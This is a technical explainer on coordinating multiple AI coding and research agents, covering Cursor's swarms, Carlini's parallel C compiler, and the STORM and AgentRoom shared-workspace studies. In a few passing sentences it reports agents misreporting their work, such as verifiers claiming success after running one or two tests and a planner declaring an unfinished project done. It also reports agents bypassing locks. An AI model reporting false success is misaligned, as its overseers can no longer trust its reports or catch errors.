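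The team also used far more computing. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from reading more, and Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. A single agent with the same token budget would have been a fairer comparison, although its context might have filled up before it could use that many tokens.

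The research system had trouble with briefs that lacked detail too. In early versions, the lead agent gave instructions like "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic responded by giving each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

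### Why reading is easier to share than writing

The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, pointed out shortly afterwards that Cognition was mainly concerned with agents that write code, and Anthropic with agents that gather information. Reading is easier to do in parallel than writing. If two sub-agents return contradictory dates for the same event, the lead agent can see both and check them. When sub-agents write code on contradictory assumptions, someone has to notice the conflict, and then one of them usually has to redo its work. Even in Anthropic's system, a single agent writes the final report.

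Anthropic had also described most coding as a poor fit for multiple agents, because fewer coding tasks are truly independent and agents weren't yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan approved of Claude Code's sub-agents as they were in June 2025, when they only answered questions and never worked at the same time as the main agent. They can now edit files and run in parallel.

This doesn't remove the problem of implicit decisions, because agents also make them when they read. Human testers found that Anthropic's early research agents preferred websites written to rank high in search engines over academic papers and other authoritative sources. When a sub-agent skips a paper, its report may not mention it. The lead agent can see when two reports contradict each other, but not when all the sub-agents have left out the same thing.

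### The single writer

In April 2026, Yan revised his position. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that some multi-agent arrangements now work well at Cognition. In most of them, only one agent makes changes while the others search, advise or review, so all the implicit decisions in the code come from one context. Yan still regards groups of agents that negotiate freely with each other as mostly a distraction. He notes that famous multi-agent projects, such as a web browser and a C compiler, had a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

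One of Cognition's arrangements is the "smart friend", a stronger model that the working model can ask for advice. The working model may not pick out the context the adviser needs, so Cognition found it practical to send a full copy with a broad question such as "what should I do?" If the answer depends on a file that the working model never opened, the adviser should tell it to read that file and ask again. Cognition's own fast model, SWE-1.5, was too weak for this, partly because it failed to detect when it needed help. Yan reports better results when Claude and GPT models advise each other, but gives no figures.

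The managed Devins stretch the single-writer rule, because each piece of the job normally has one writer but the job as a whole has several. Yan names three problems that Cognition had to work on:

- Managers gave overly detailed instructions even when they didn't know the code well enough.
- Agents assumed that they shared state with the agents they had started.
- Agents didn't pass on discoveries that other agents needed, unless Cognition specifically arranged for it.

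The second problem could arise in the shop if the parent told C to "use the new formatting function" when only the parent's copy of the code had it. C might then write its own version, and the shop would have two formatting functions. Yan attributes the third problem to training, since models had rarely practised tasks that required passing messages between other agents. He doesn't say how often any of these problems occurred.

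### A reviewer without the writer's context

Cognition also has a second agent, Devin Review, check the code that Devin writes. By the company's own count, Devin Review finds an average of 2 bugs per pull request, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors, missing edge cases and security holes. Yan says the reviewer works best when it starts without any of Devin's context.

He gives two reasons. A reviewer that doesn't know the instructions has to work out what the code does by reading it, and may question choices the writer accepted because the user asked for them, such as an insecure way of storing passwords. The reviewer also starts with a short context, while the writer may have accumulated hours of searches, commands and abandoned attempts. It looks at the changes and then reads whatever else it needs.

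A reviewer without the instructions will also report some intended behavior as bugs. If the owner doesn't want coupons to apply to shipping, the reviewer may report that A forgot to discount the shipping. Devin therefore checks the reports against what the user asked for and decides which to act on. Yan gives no figures for false alarms or for a reviewer that shares the writer's context, so the count of 2 bugs doesn't show how much the clean context contributes.

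*Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a model reviewed its work better in a new session, where it saw only the finished work, than when asked to review it twice in the original conversation. The second review in that conversation brought no clear improvement. The wording of the reviews differed between the two conditions, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* also recommends a fresh sub-agent for reviews, because it doesn't inherit the main conversation's assumptions.

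A new context doesn't change the model, however. Yan argues that two agents running the same model share fewer biases than one person doing both jobs, and that any remaining bias comes from high-quality training. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. In its tests, models modernized old code, and 262 of the rewrites behaved differently from the original. When asked to check their own rewrites, the models approved 83 of these faulty ones (31.7%). Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100%.

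*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) also found that reviewing its own drafts helped GPT-5.5 in Codex but not Claude Opus 4.7. Claude had spent more than twice as long on each task, so it may already have caught most of the errors a review would find. Reviewers also sometimes broke working code, for instance by tidying up an edge case that the writer had handled correctly.

Anthropic warns against giving planning, coding, testing and review to separate agents, because each handoff loses information. In one such experiment, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. But Anthropic does recommend a separate agent for verification, which can require less context. An agent that runs the shop's tests and reports the failures needs only the code and the criteria, while one that has to decide whether to redesign the checkout needs the reasons for A's design. Even a simple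 verifier needs precise instructions, since some run one or two tests and then report success.

### When each agent knows something different

Separate contexts can also make it harder for agents to decide well together. Psychologists study this problem in human groups with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice and the facts that favour the right one are spread among the members.

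Suppose four agents must choose between two payment providers for the shop. All four know three advantages of provider X and one of provider Y. Each also knows another advantage of Y that the others don't. Every agent therefore knows three advantages of X and two of Y, so they all initially favour X. Together they know five advantages of Y, and if the advantages are equally important, Y is the better choice.

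Anthropic ran such tests in 2026 with groups of four agents that discussed and then voted on two options in matters such as hiring, investment or buying property. It ran 400 episodes for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly 100% of episodes, so the decisions themselves were easy.

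To succeed, an agent has to recognise that its own fact matters and mention it, and the others have to give it enough weight to change their minds. Anthropic compares the failures with those of human groups, where people discuss what everyone already knows and often don't mention or defend what only they know. *Consilience* (2026) traces the tests to work by Stasser and Titus in 1985 and cites a 2012 meta-analysis with the same finding about human discussions. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) also reports consistent failures in groups of language models and introduces a benchmark of 65 such tasks.

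A parent with sub-agents can avoid the vote by collecting the facts and deciding alone. This should work better the more its sub-agents report what they found rather than just recommend an option. If each of the four only reported "X looks better", the parent would choose X as well. In Anthropic's test, all the facts fitted easily into one context. In a large job they may not, and then the sub-agents have to leave some out before anyone knows which ones matter.

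Agents can't solve this just by trusting each other more. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate as the lies became more frequent, while Sonnet models fell to 62%. A group that accepts every unusual claim will do better on hidden profiles, but it will also believe a lying scout or a mistaken sub-agent. Agents can also copy each other's misconduct, as well as their errors.

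## Dividing the work so that agents do not duplicate it

Agents with separate contexts can also do the same work twice. Suppose the shop's prices are already in cents. Agent A writes a function to calculate the discount at checkout, and agent C, in another worktree, writes one to calculate it for the invoice. A 10% coupon on a $12.55 item takes off 125.5 cents. If A's function rounds this up and C's rounds it down, the customer pays $11.29 but the invoice shows $11.30. Git merges both functions without a conflict because they are in different files, and the owner then has to maintain both.

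### Why copies of a model choose alike

Isolated agents can't see what the others have started, and copies of one model tend to start with the same idea, just as 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. In a writing workshop run by Anthropic, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, more than half built a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

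A rough calculation shows how much such similarity can cost. If *n* agents each pick one of *m* tasks at random, without seeing the others' choices, the average number of different tasks they cover is

*m*(1 − (1 − 1/*m*)<sup>*n*</sup>).

For 16 agents and 100 tasks, this gives an average of 14.9 different tasks, so the agents duplicate very little work. But suppose one task seems the obvious place to start, and each agent has a 60% chance of picking it, the same proportion as with the branch name. If the agents otherwise pick at random from the other 99, the 16 agents cover only about seven tasks on average. The 60% is only an illustration, because choosing a task is different from choosing a name. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on the same model.

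A parent agent that knows all the tasks can avoid duplicated work by assigning each one to a single sub-agent. This is harder in a search, where nobody knows in advance what there is to find.

### A search for software flaws

Anthropic compared two ways of using Claude Mythos Preview to look for security holes in open-source software. In one, Anthropic assigned each agent a section of code to search independently. In the other, the swarm of 45 agents mentioned earlier shared a forum, chose where to look, and reviewed each other's finds. A separate agent then decided whether each hole the swarm reported was real and new.

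Anthropic considers the swarm and the independent agents comparable in each project's core directories, the only places it told the independent agents to search. The independent agents found 21 holes using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3.2 per million. The swarm found 266 using 27 million, or about 9.9 per million, but about half of those were outside the core directories. Counting only its finds in the core, the swarm's rate was about 4.9 per million. The remaining gap could be chance, since the independent agents found only 21 holes. The 4.9 figure also understates the swarm's rate in the core, because the swarm spent some of its tokens elsewhere.

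Only 12 holes appeared in both sets of results, so Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But those 12 were more than half of the independent agents' total. The independent agents added only nine holes that the swarm had missed, while the swarm added 254. However, the independent agents used a quarter of the tokens and might have found many more with the same budget.

Anthropic reports that the swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of hole, and it expects this approach to beat uncoordinated searching. The experiment can't show how much the forum helped, because the swarm had both the forum and the freedom to search anywhere. A third group with that freedom but no forum would have separated the two effects. The count of 266 also leaves out repeated finds, so it doesn't show how often the agents duplicated each other's work.

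Assigning each agent a place to look prevents duplication, but then no agent looks in the places that weren't assigned. In this case, those places contained about half of what the swarm found.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The agents worked in separate containers and shared a repository, with no parent agent to assign the work. After each task, the harness started a new session in a fresh container. The new agent had no memory of earlier sessions, so it relied on the code and progress notes in the repository.

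To claim a task, an agent created a text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, in a folder named current_tasks, and deleted it after merging its work. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only the first claim and the second agent had to choose another task. This works only if both agents give the task the same name. Git would have accepted parse_if_statement.txt and if_else_parsing.txt as separate claims, so the similarity between copies of a model may have helped by making agents more likely to choose the same name.

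At first, hundreds of tests were failing, and each agent could pick a different one. When the compiler passed 99% of the tests, the agents moved on to compiling different small open-source programs. This division stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one large task. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they were no more useful than a single agent.

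Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the finished kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the script could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. Halving the number of suspect files each time would find one faulty file among 1,000 in about ten attempts. The agents could now work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further search.

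The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build Linux for three types of processor, although it relies on GCC for one part of the x86 version. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler project, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

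Claims didn't prevent all duplication. Agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so Carlini gave one agent the job of finding and combining duplicate code. Two agents can claim different tasks that need the same function, as A and C do with the discount. Carlini's solution for the kernel depended on having another compiler that already worked, but most projects, including the web shop, have no finished version to compare with.

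### Cursor's early swarms

Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, has tried several ways of dividing a project among hundreds of agents. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described the first attempts in January 2026. Agents of equal rank used a common file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. A lock was supposed to let only one agent change the file at a time, but agents held it too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Carlini's agents avoided this because each claim had its own file, so no agent had to lock a common list.

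Cursor then removed the lock and let an agent save a change only if the file had not changed since the agent read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents now made small, safe changes and avoided difficult problems. Since they all had the same role, none was responsible for the whole project.

The next versions separated planning from coding. Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains why the first of these failed too. When one agent planned everything in advance, the whole system had to wait for the slowest worker and couldn't adapt to new problems. When one agent had to plan, assign, review and merge, it sometimes stopped for no reason, did the coding itself or announced that the project was finished when it wasn't.

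In the design Cursor settled on, a root planner is responsible for the whole job and writes no code. It can hand part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the repository and sends the planner a report with any concerns and unexpected findings. Workers don't communicate with each other, so the planners are responsible for avoiding duplication.

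Agents still sometimes converged on one problem, as they had with the Linux kernel. Cursor at first required every commit to be error-free, so a single typo could hold up the whole system. Many agents then left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor then tolerated a small number of errors, assuming another agent would soon fix them, and cleaned up the code before a release. It also removed an agent that checked and merged all the workers' output, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

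In its main test, the swarm spent about a week building a web browser. It wrote more than a million lines of code and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin later wrote that the browser proved the idea could work but fell far short of polished software.

### The SQLite rebuild

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) compared the old swarm with a redesigned one. Both swarms had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. They had the 835-page SQLite manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor graded the results with millions of database queries that the agents didn't know about.

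The most serious coordination failure in the old swarm was what Lin calls "split-brain" design, in which two planners, unaware of each other, built the same thing in different ways in different parts of the code. A run with Grok 4.5 produced three separate SQL packages. In the new swarm, planners must make the design decisions themselves before they delegate, and make sure that no two parts of the job require the same decision.

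Planners that knew about each other but disagreed also kept reversing each other's changes. Cursor now has agents record decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision contains a compiler-checked reference to the document. If planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references carry the result to the dependent code.

The table compares the two runs with Grok 4.5. Cursor paused the old run before its second hour ended, while the new one ran for four hours.

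| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts in the whole run | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Rust packages | 54 | 9 |

The new swarm avoided conflicts mainly by making far fewer changes. Commits fell about as steeply as conflicts, so these figures don't show that an individual commit became much less likely to conflict. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's Composer 2.5 as worker, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one used 9,908. Duplicated work probably explains some of the difference, though Lin doesn't say how much.

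Cursor also replaced Git with its own version control system, which has handled peaks of about 1,000 commits a second. The new system's speed can't explain the better result with Grok, because that run averaged only about 500 commits an hour, half the rate the browser swarm had reached with Git. The system also helps coordinate the agents. When two changes conflict, a neutral agent resolves them. Lin had written in January that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but by July he had found that they usually overwrote the other change or abandoned their own. When a worker reports that a file has grown too large, the system blocks new commits to it until another agent has split it up.

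After four hours, the new swarm passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. Every version of the new swarm later reached 100%. These are Cursor's own results for its product. Cursor also changed the planning rules, conflict handling, reviews and shared notes all at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the rule against split-brain design contributed. SQLite also has an unusually detailed manual, which leaves fewer questions for planners to answer differently.

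Once the planner has made the difficult decisions, cheaper models can do most of the coding. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Composer 2.5 for the workers cost $1,339, compared with $10,565 for GPT-5.5 in both roles, and the quality was similar. The workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run.

### Which tasks gain from splitting

The compiler and the database show that agents can divide a large project, but neither project measured whether a single agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested a single agent against four kinds of team:

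- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a parent assigns work to three sub-agents and checks what they return.
- **Decentralised:** three agents discuss the task over several rounds and try to agree.
- **Hybrid:** a parent directs the sub-agents, which can also message each other.

The table shows how the worst and best of these teams did compared with the single agent. Gains are relative, so the 80.8% in the first row is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

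| Task | Single agent's score | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

The financial questions are easy to divide. One agent can read the news and regulatory reports, another can read the company's filings, and a third can look at its operations, and the parent then combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, and a single agent looks up a recipe, places the materials and crafts the item. In one example, the team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory. The recipe took one quick lookup and every agent could already see the inventory, so only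 the third agent's work was necessary.

The researchers gave teams and single agents the same token budget, an average of 4,800 per attempt. The gain in financial analysis therefore didn't come from using more tokens, as it may have in Anthropic's research system. But the budget was very small and put teams at a disadvantage. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns and a centralised team 27.7, so the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the team about 170. A coding agent often reads more than either amount in one file.

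The bug-fixing results come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so the small losses there are uncertain. Each task was also a single repair with little to divide, so the results may not apply to a project like the C compiler.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, but this rule is doubtful. On the office tasks, the single agent solved 62.9%, and the decentralised team still did slightly better. The threshold comes from a statistical link between the single agent's score and the effect of adding agents, but that link was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks. Even with that adjustment, tasks on which a single agent does well were also easier for teams. In a later check on web research, the best team raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's score from 36% to 50%, but GPT-5.2's only from 45%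 to 48%.

The study also measured how similar the agents' outputs were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.48 for independent agents, 0.50 for decentralised teams and 0.41 for centralised ones, so a parent agent reduced the overlap only a little. Similar outputs can come from duplicated work or from agents correctly agreeing.

### What "17.2 times" measures

The study's best-known figure is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a parent that checks their work limits this to 4.4 times. The figure is 7.8 for decentralised teams and 5.1 for hybrid teams. Amplifying errors 17.2 times cannot mean giving 17.2 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed more than half the time.

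The figure is what the researchers call trace-level amplification. They analysed the tokens in the records of each run to estimate how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination between agents, with the single agent set at 1. For wrong answers, they use a separate measure,

*A*<sub>task</sub> = *E*<sub>team</sub> / *E*<sub>single</sub>,

where *E* is the share of tasks that the team or the single agent fails. They put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. On average, the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks and the independent team 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. The centralised team failed 53.7%, almost the same as the single agent. Checking the sub-agents' work thus removed most of the disadvantage, but on average it didn't make the team better than one agent.

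Trace-level amplification also didn't predict performance on its own once the researchers took the other measures of coordination into account.

### How many agents to use

Kim and colleagues also found that teams with Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while centralised teams with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. Total token use still rose as more agents joined, and low use per agent doesn't show that the agents avoided repeating each other's work. CAID did best on Commit0-Lite with four engineer agents, while Cursor has run hundreds of agents on one project.

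These numbers vary so much partly because some jobs have more separate pieces than others. Carlini's 16 agents were useful when there were hundreds of failing tests, but the same team running the same models didn't help when there was only one bug.

### Splitting the web-shop job

Cursor's rule for planners also works for the shop. If two agents would need to answer the same question, the parent should answer it before they start, or give it to one agent and have the other use the result. To find these overlaps, the parent can list the questions each agent will face in the three tasks.

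| Question | Agents that need the answer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Does the shop store prices in dollars or cents? | A, B and C | The parent, before the split |
| How does the shop display a price? | A, B and C | The parent, before the split |
| How does the shop round a discount? | A and C | A, which saves the amount with the order |
| How should existing prices be converted? | B | B |
| What does an invoice look like? | C | C |

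The parent then makes one commit with a function for reading a price in cents, a function for displaying it and an empty discount field in the order. A calculates the discount and fills in the field. C prints the value in the field instead of calculating a discount, so the invoice can't differ from the payment by a cent. C doesn't have to wait for A, because it can test the invoice with a made-up order that already has a discount. In CAID's dependency graph, the three tasks had to run one after another, but after this commit they can run at the same time.

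If settling these questions takes the parent longer than writing the code, one agent should do the whole job. That may well be true of three small changes to a small shop.

After the merge, the owner might want a search for code that still treats prices as dollars. Three agents given only that instruction would probably all start with the checkout code. The parent should give two of them separate lists of folders and have the third search everywhere else, in case the lists leave something out.

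## Shared workspaces with claims, live merging and message boards

Suppose the parent had overlooked the price format in its preparatory commit. In separate worktrees, the mistake in A's $5 welcome coupon would not surface until after the merge at the earliest. In a shared folder, A might open pricing.py after B had saved the new version, see that prices are now in cents, and write the coupon as 500. If A finished first, B would find coupons.py while looking for code that reads prices and convert it with the rest. The agents would not have to message each other, and nobody would have to anticipate what either one needed.

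Liu and colleagues make this their main argument for sharing. They add that an agent can adapt more easily while the reasons for its code are still in its context. By the time of a merge, other code may already depend on the wrong assumption. But agents that change the same code at once can still cause lost updates and stale reads, so a shared folder needs some protection.

### Locks, claims and version checks

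The simplest protection is an exclusive lock. A locks pricing.py, reads it, makes its changes, saves the file and releases the lock. If B needs the file in the meantime, it waits, then reads the version with A's coupons. This prevents lost updates, but an agent may hold the lock for minutes. If every ten-minute task needs the same lock for four minutes, the team can finish only one task every four minutes, or 2.5 times a single agent's pace, however many agents join. Cursor's early swarms lost most of their speed this way. Two agents can also block each other permanently if A holds pricing.py and waits for checkout.py while B holds checkout.py and waits for pricing.py. A time limit on locks, or a fixed order for taking them, prevents this.

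An advisory claim is less strict because the system refuses a second claim on the same file but doesn't stop anyone from writing to it. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) built such a system for coding agents that share a folder and a message board. Each agent is instructed to look up existing claims, claim the files it wants, and choose others if the system refuses. It should also check for news between subtasks and announce when it has finished.

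Agents sometimes had good reason to ignore a claim. In one run, an agent found that a faulty line in another agent's file was making the tests fail, so it corrected the line and apologised on the board. A strict lock would have blocked that repair. In 39 of 65 runs, the agents had claimed every file they changed. A model that graded the programs from 0 to 1 gave those runs an average of 0.58, compared with 0.67 for the others. These scores are no evidence that following the rules improved the code, though they don't show that breaking them helps either.

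Agents can also leave work unclaimed by yielding to each other. In a run with four agents, two claimed the same two files within seconds of each other. One gave up both files, and three seconds later the other did too. The second agent then reclaimed them, but almost five minutes later it still hadn't written one of the files, and a third agent stepped in.

Agents can claim tasks without a central coordinator. In the system that *CodeCRDT* describes, an agent writes its name next to a free task, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If two agents wrote their names at the same time, a fixed rule picks the winner, and the loser looks for another task. The proof that only one agent can win assumes that every copy of the list agrees by the second reading. But the paper reports that half of all updates take 50 milliseconds or longer to reach the other agents, and one in twenty takes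 at least 200. Two agents could therefore each see their own name and both start. A longer wait would make this much less likely and add little delay, since a model takes seconds to write its code.

A version check lets every agent work without waiting and looks for changes only when an agent saves. Liu and colleagues built STORM on the version numbers described earlier. Suppose A and B both read version 4 of pricing.py, and B saves version 5. When A tries to save, STORM rejects the save because A worked from version 4. It sends A the current file and a list of B's changes, so A can add the coupon to the code that calculates in cents. STORM also briefly reserves the file for A, because the two agents could otherwise keep invalidating each other's work.

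The check also covers files that an agent has only read. When C tries to save invoice.py, STORM rejects the save and reports that pricing.py has changed, so C can correct invoice.py before saving it.

However, the check can miss a conflict. If C saves invoice.py just before B saves pricing.py, STORM accepts both, because C's information was still current and invoice.py did not exist when B searched for code that reads prices. The invoice is wrong, and no agent gets a warning.

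STORM can reject only changes made through its own editing tool. If an agent changes a file with a shell command, STORM can only detect the change afterwards. It also rejects compatible changes to different functions in the same file, so a file that every agent edits becomes a bottleneck.

### Live merging with CRDTs

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) lets agents edit the same text simultaneously without rejecting any of their changes. Each agent edits its own copy, and the copies exchange changes in the background. Every character has a permanent identifier, so an insertion refers to the character before it rather than to a position that other edits might shift. If two agents insert text at the same place, a fixed rule decides whose text comes first. Any two copies that have received the same changes therefore contain the same text, regardless of the order in which the changes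 arrived. Some collaborative document editors work this way.

Identical copies can still contain a wrong program. Suppose a function in pricing.py ends with `return total`, in dollars. A adds ` - coupon` to the end of the line to subtract the coupon. At the same moment, B adds ` * 100` to convert the total to cents. The CRDT keeps both additions, and its rule puts them in one of two orders. For a $20 T-shirt with the $5 coupon, the results are:

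- `return total - coupon * 100` gives −480 cents, so the shop owes the customer money.
- `return total * 100 - coupon` gives 1,995 cents, the same $19.95 as before.

The correct result is 1,500 cents, which requires `(total - coupon) * 100`, but neither agent wrote the brackets. Git would have reported a textual conflict here. The CRDT merges the edits without interrupting the agents, so they get no warning.

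*CodeCRDT* tested live merging with up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents on six small web-interface tasks. One agent wrote an outline with gaps, others claimed the gaps and filled them in, and another checked the result. Each task ran 50 times with the agents working in parallel and 50 times in sequence, for 600 runs in total.

| Task | Time in sequence | Time in parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
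|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21.1% | −11% |
| Text editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29.1% | +98% |
| Work timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39.4% | +189% |

Overall, parallel work was 13.1% slower. On the three tasks where parallel agents were slower, they also wrote far more code, and according to the paper they took less time per character on five of the six tasks. But a user waits for the whole program, and extra code helps only if it is useful. A model graded the parallel versions 25% higher for runtime performance and 7.7% lower for code quality. No person checked those grades.

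The copies always converged, but an inspection of 60 runs found semantic conflicts. The paper gives a preliminary rate of 5 to 10%. It also reports rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5 to 10% if they measure the same thing. This inconsistency makes the estimate hard to use. The experiment also can't show whether sharing is better than isolation, because the agents shared one document in both arrangements.

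### Shared folders compared with merging afterwards

Cho and Lee did compare the two. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had ten minutes to write a financial ledger with at least 15 files. Each pair used about the same amount of computing, which was about twice as much as a single agent used with the same time limit. A model graded the code, and the researchers ran the finished programs and counted how many of ten functions worked.

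| Arrangement | Graded runs | Quality (0 to 1) | Working functions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents in separate folders, combined afterwards | 12 | 0.456 | 1.00 |
| One agent | 32 | 0.544 | 3.67 |
| Two agents in a shared folder with live merging | 11 | 0.575 | 4.91 |
| The same, with instructions to cooperate | 7 | 0.588 | 4.70 |
| The same, with instructions, claims and a message board | 14 | 0.669 | 5.06 |

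The full system, AgentRoom, scored 0.213 higher than the agents in separate folders, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.003). But when the separate folders were combined, if both agents had written a file with the same name, the later version replaced the earlier one. Both usually wrote a server.ts, the file that starts the program and connects its parts, so one agent's version was lost. The combined programs all started, but none of the other nine functions worked in any of them. Git would have reported a conflict over server.ts, and a procedure like CAID's would have sent it back to an agent. The experiment therefore shows that a shared folder works better than this crude merging, but does not show whether it works better than careful merging.

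Cho and Lee conclude that coordination is the key design choice, rather than parallel work or the CRDT, but their evidence for this is weaker. The quality grade rose from 0.588 to 0.669 when claims and the board were added, but they acknowledge that the increase could be due to chance. The full system and a plain shared folder produced nearly the same number of working functions.

AgentRoom also made agents less likely to give up early, typically with one file unfinished. Across four tasks and three models, this happened in 31% of 131 runs with one agent and 5% of 94 runs with two. If two agents each had a 31% chance of giving up and didn't influence each other, both would give up about 10% of the time, so much of the improvement may come simply from having a second agent.

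The average grade on the ledger task fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four, which is lower than with one agent. AgentRoom has no parent to divide the work, so the agents have to negotiate who does what within the same ten minutes.

STORM does have a manager, which assigns separate files to each agent and reviews the results. As the maximum team size increased from two to eight agents, STORM's score on Commit0-Lite, the set of 16 Python libraries used to test CAID, rose from 71.3% to 87.1%. The total cost rose from $199 to $429. The next table compares STORM with a single agent and a team in worktrees. The teams had four agents on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench, which has 20 research papers to reproduce.

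| Tasks | Model | One agent | Worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Commit0-Lite | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| Commit0-Lite | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |
| PaperBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| PaperBench | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.7 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| PaperBench | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9 | 55.8 | 66.5 |

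STORM beat worktrees in all six comparisons, but on Commit0-Lite a single agent did better than STORM with two of the three models. These scores weight every library equally. If every test is weighted equally instead, large libraries dominate the score and STORM leads with all three models. With Qwen, for example, STORM passed 74.2% of the tests for babel, a library with thousands of tests, while the single agent passed 3.6%.

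STORM's 18.7-point lead over worktrees with Claude probably overstates the benefit of sharing. On one small library, pyjwt, the worktree team passed 5.8% of the tests, while STORM and the single agent both passed all of them. That library accounts for 5.9 points of the gap. STORM also cost $292 for the 16 libraries, compared with $212 for worktrees and $66 for one agent. The worktree team did worse than a single agent on Commit0-Lite with every model, although Geng and Neubig found a gain for worktrees on the same libraries. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for their scores.

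STORM's most useful result may be about comments. Its instructions require each agent to write a one-line comment above every block it changes, giving its name and the purpose of the change. Agent B might write `# agent_B: all prices are in whole cents`. Without these comments, STORM's score with Claude fell from 82.5% to 70.9%, a loss of 11.6 points from its 18.7-point gain. Short explanations where other agents will read them seem to have helped more than the version checks and shared folder did on their own.

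Some of the gain also came from dividing the work better. On the library jinja, agents in worktrees found out only at the merge that their tasks depended on the same file, utils.py. STORM's manager had spotted this dependency beforehand and given that file and a closely related one to the same agent. STORM passed 47.1% of jinja's tests and the worktree team 5.8%, but a manager using worktrees could have divided the tasks the same way.

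Sharing a workspace didn't always produce better results. On one PaperBench paper, where the parts of the job fitted into separate files, the worktree team scored 98.2 and STORM scored 72.8.

### Messages without shared files

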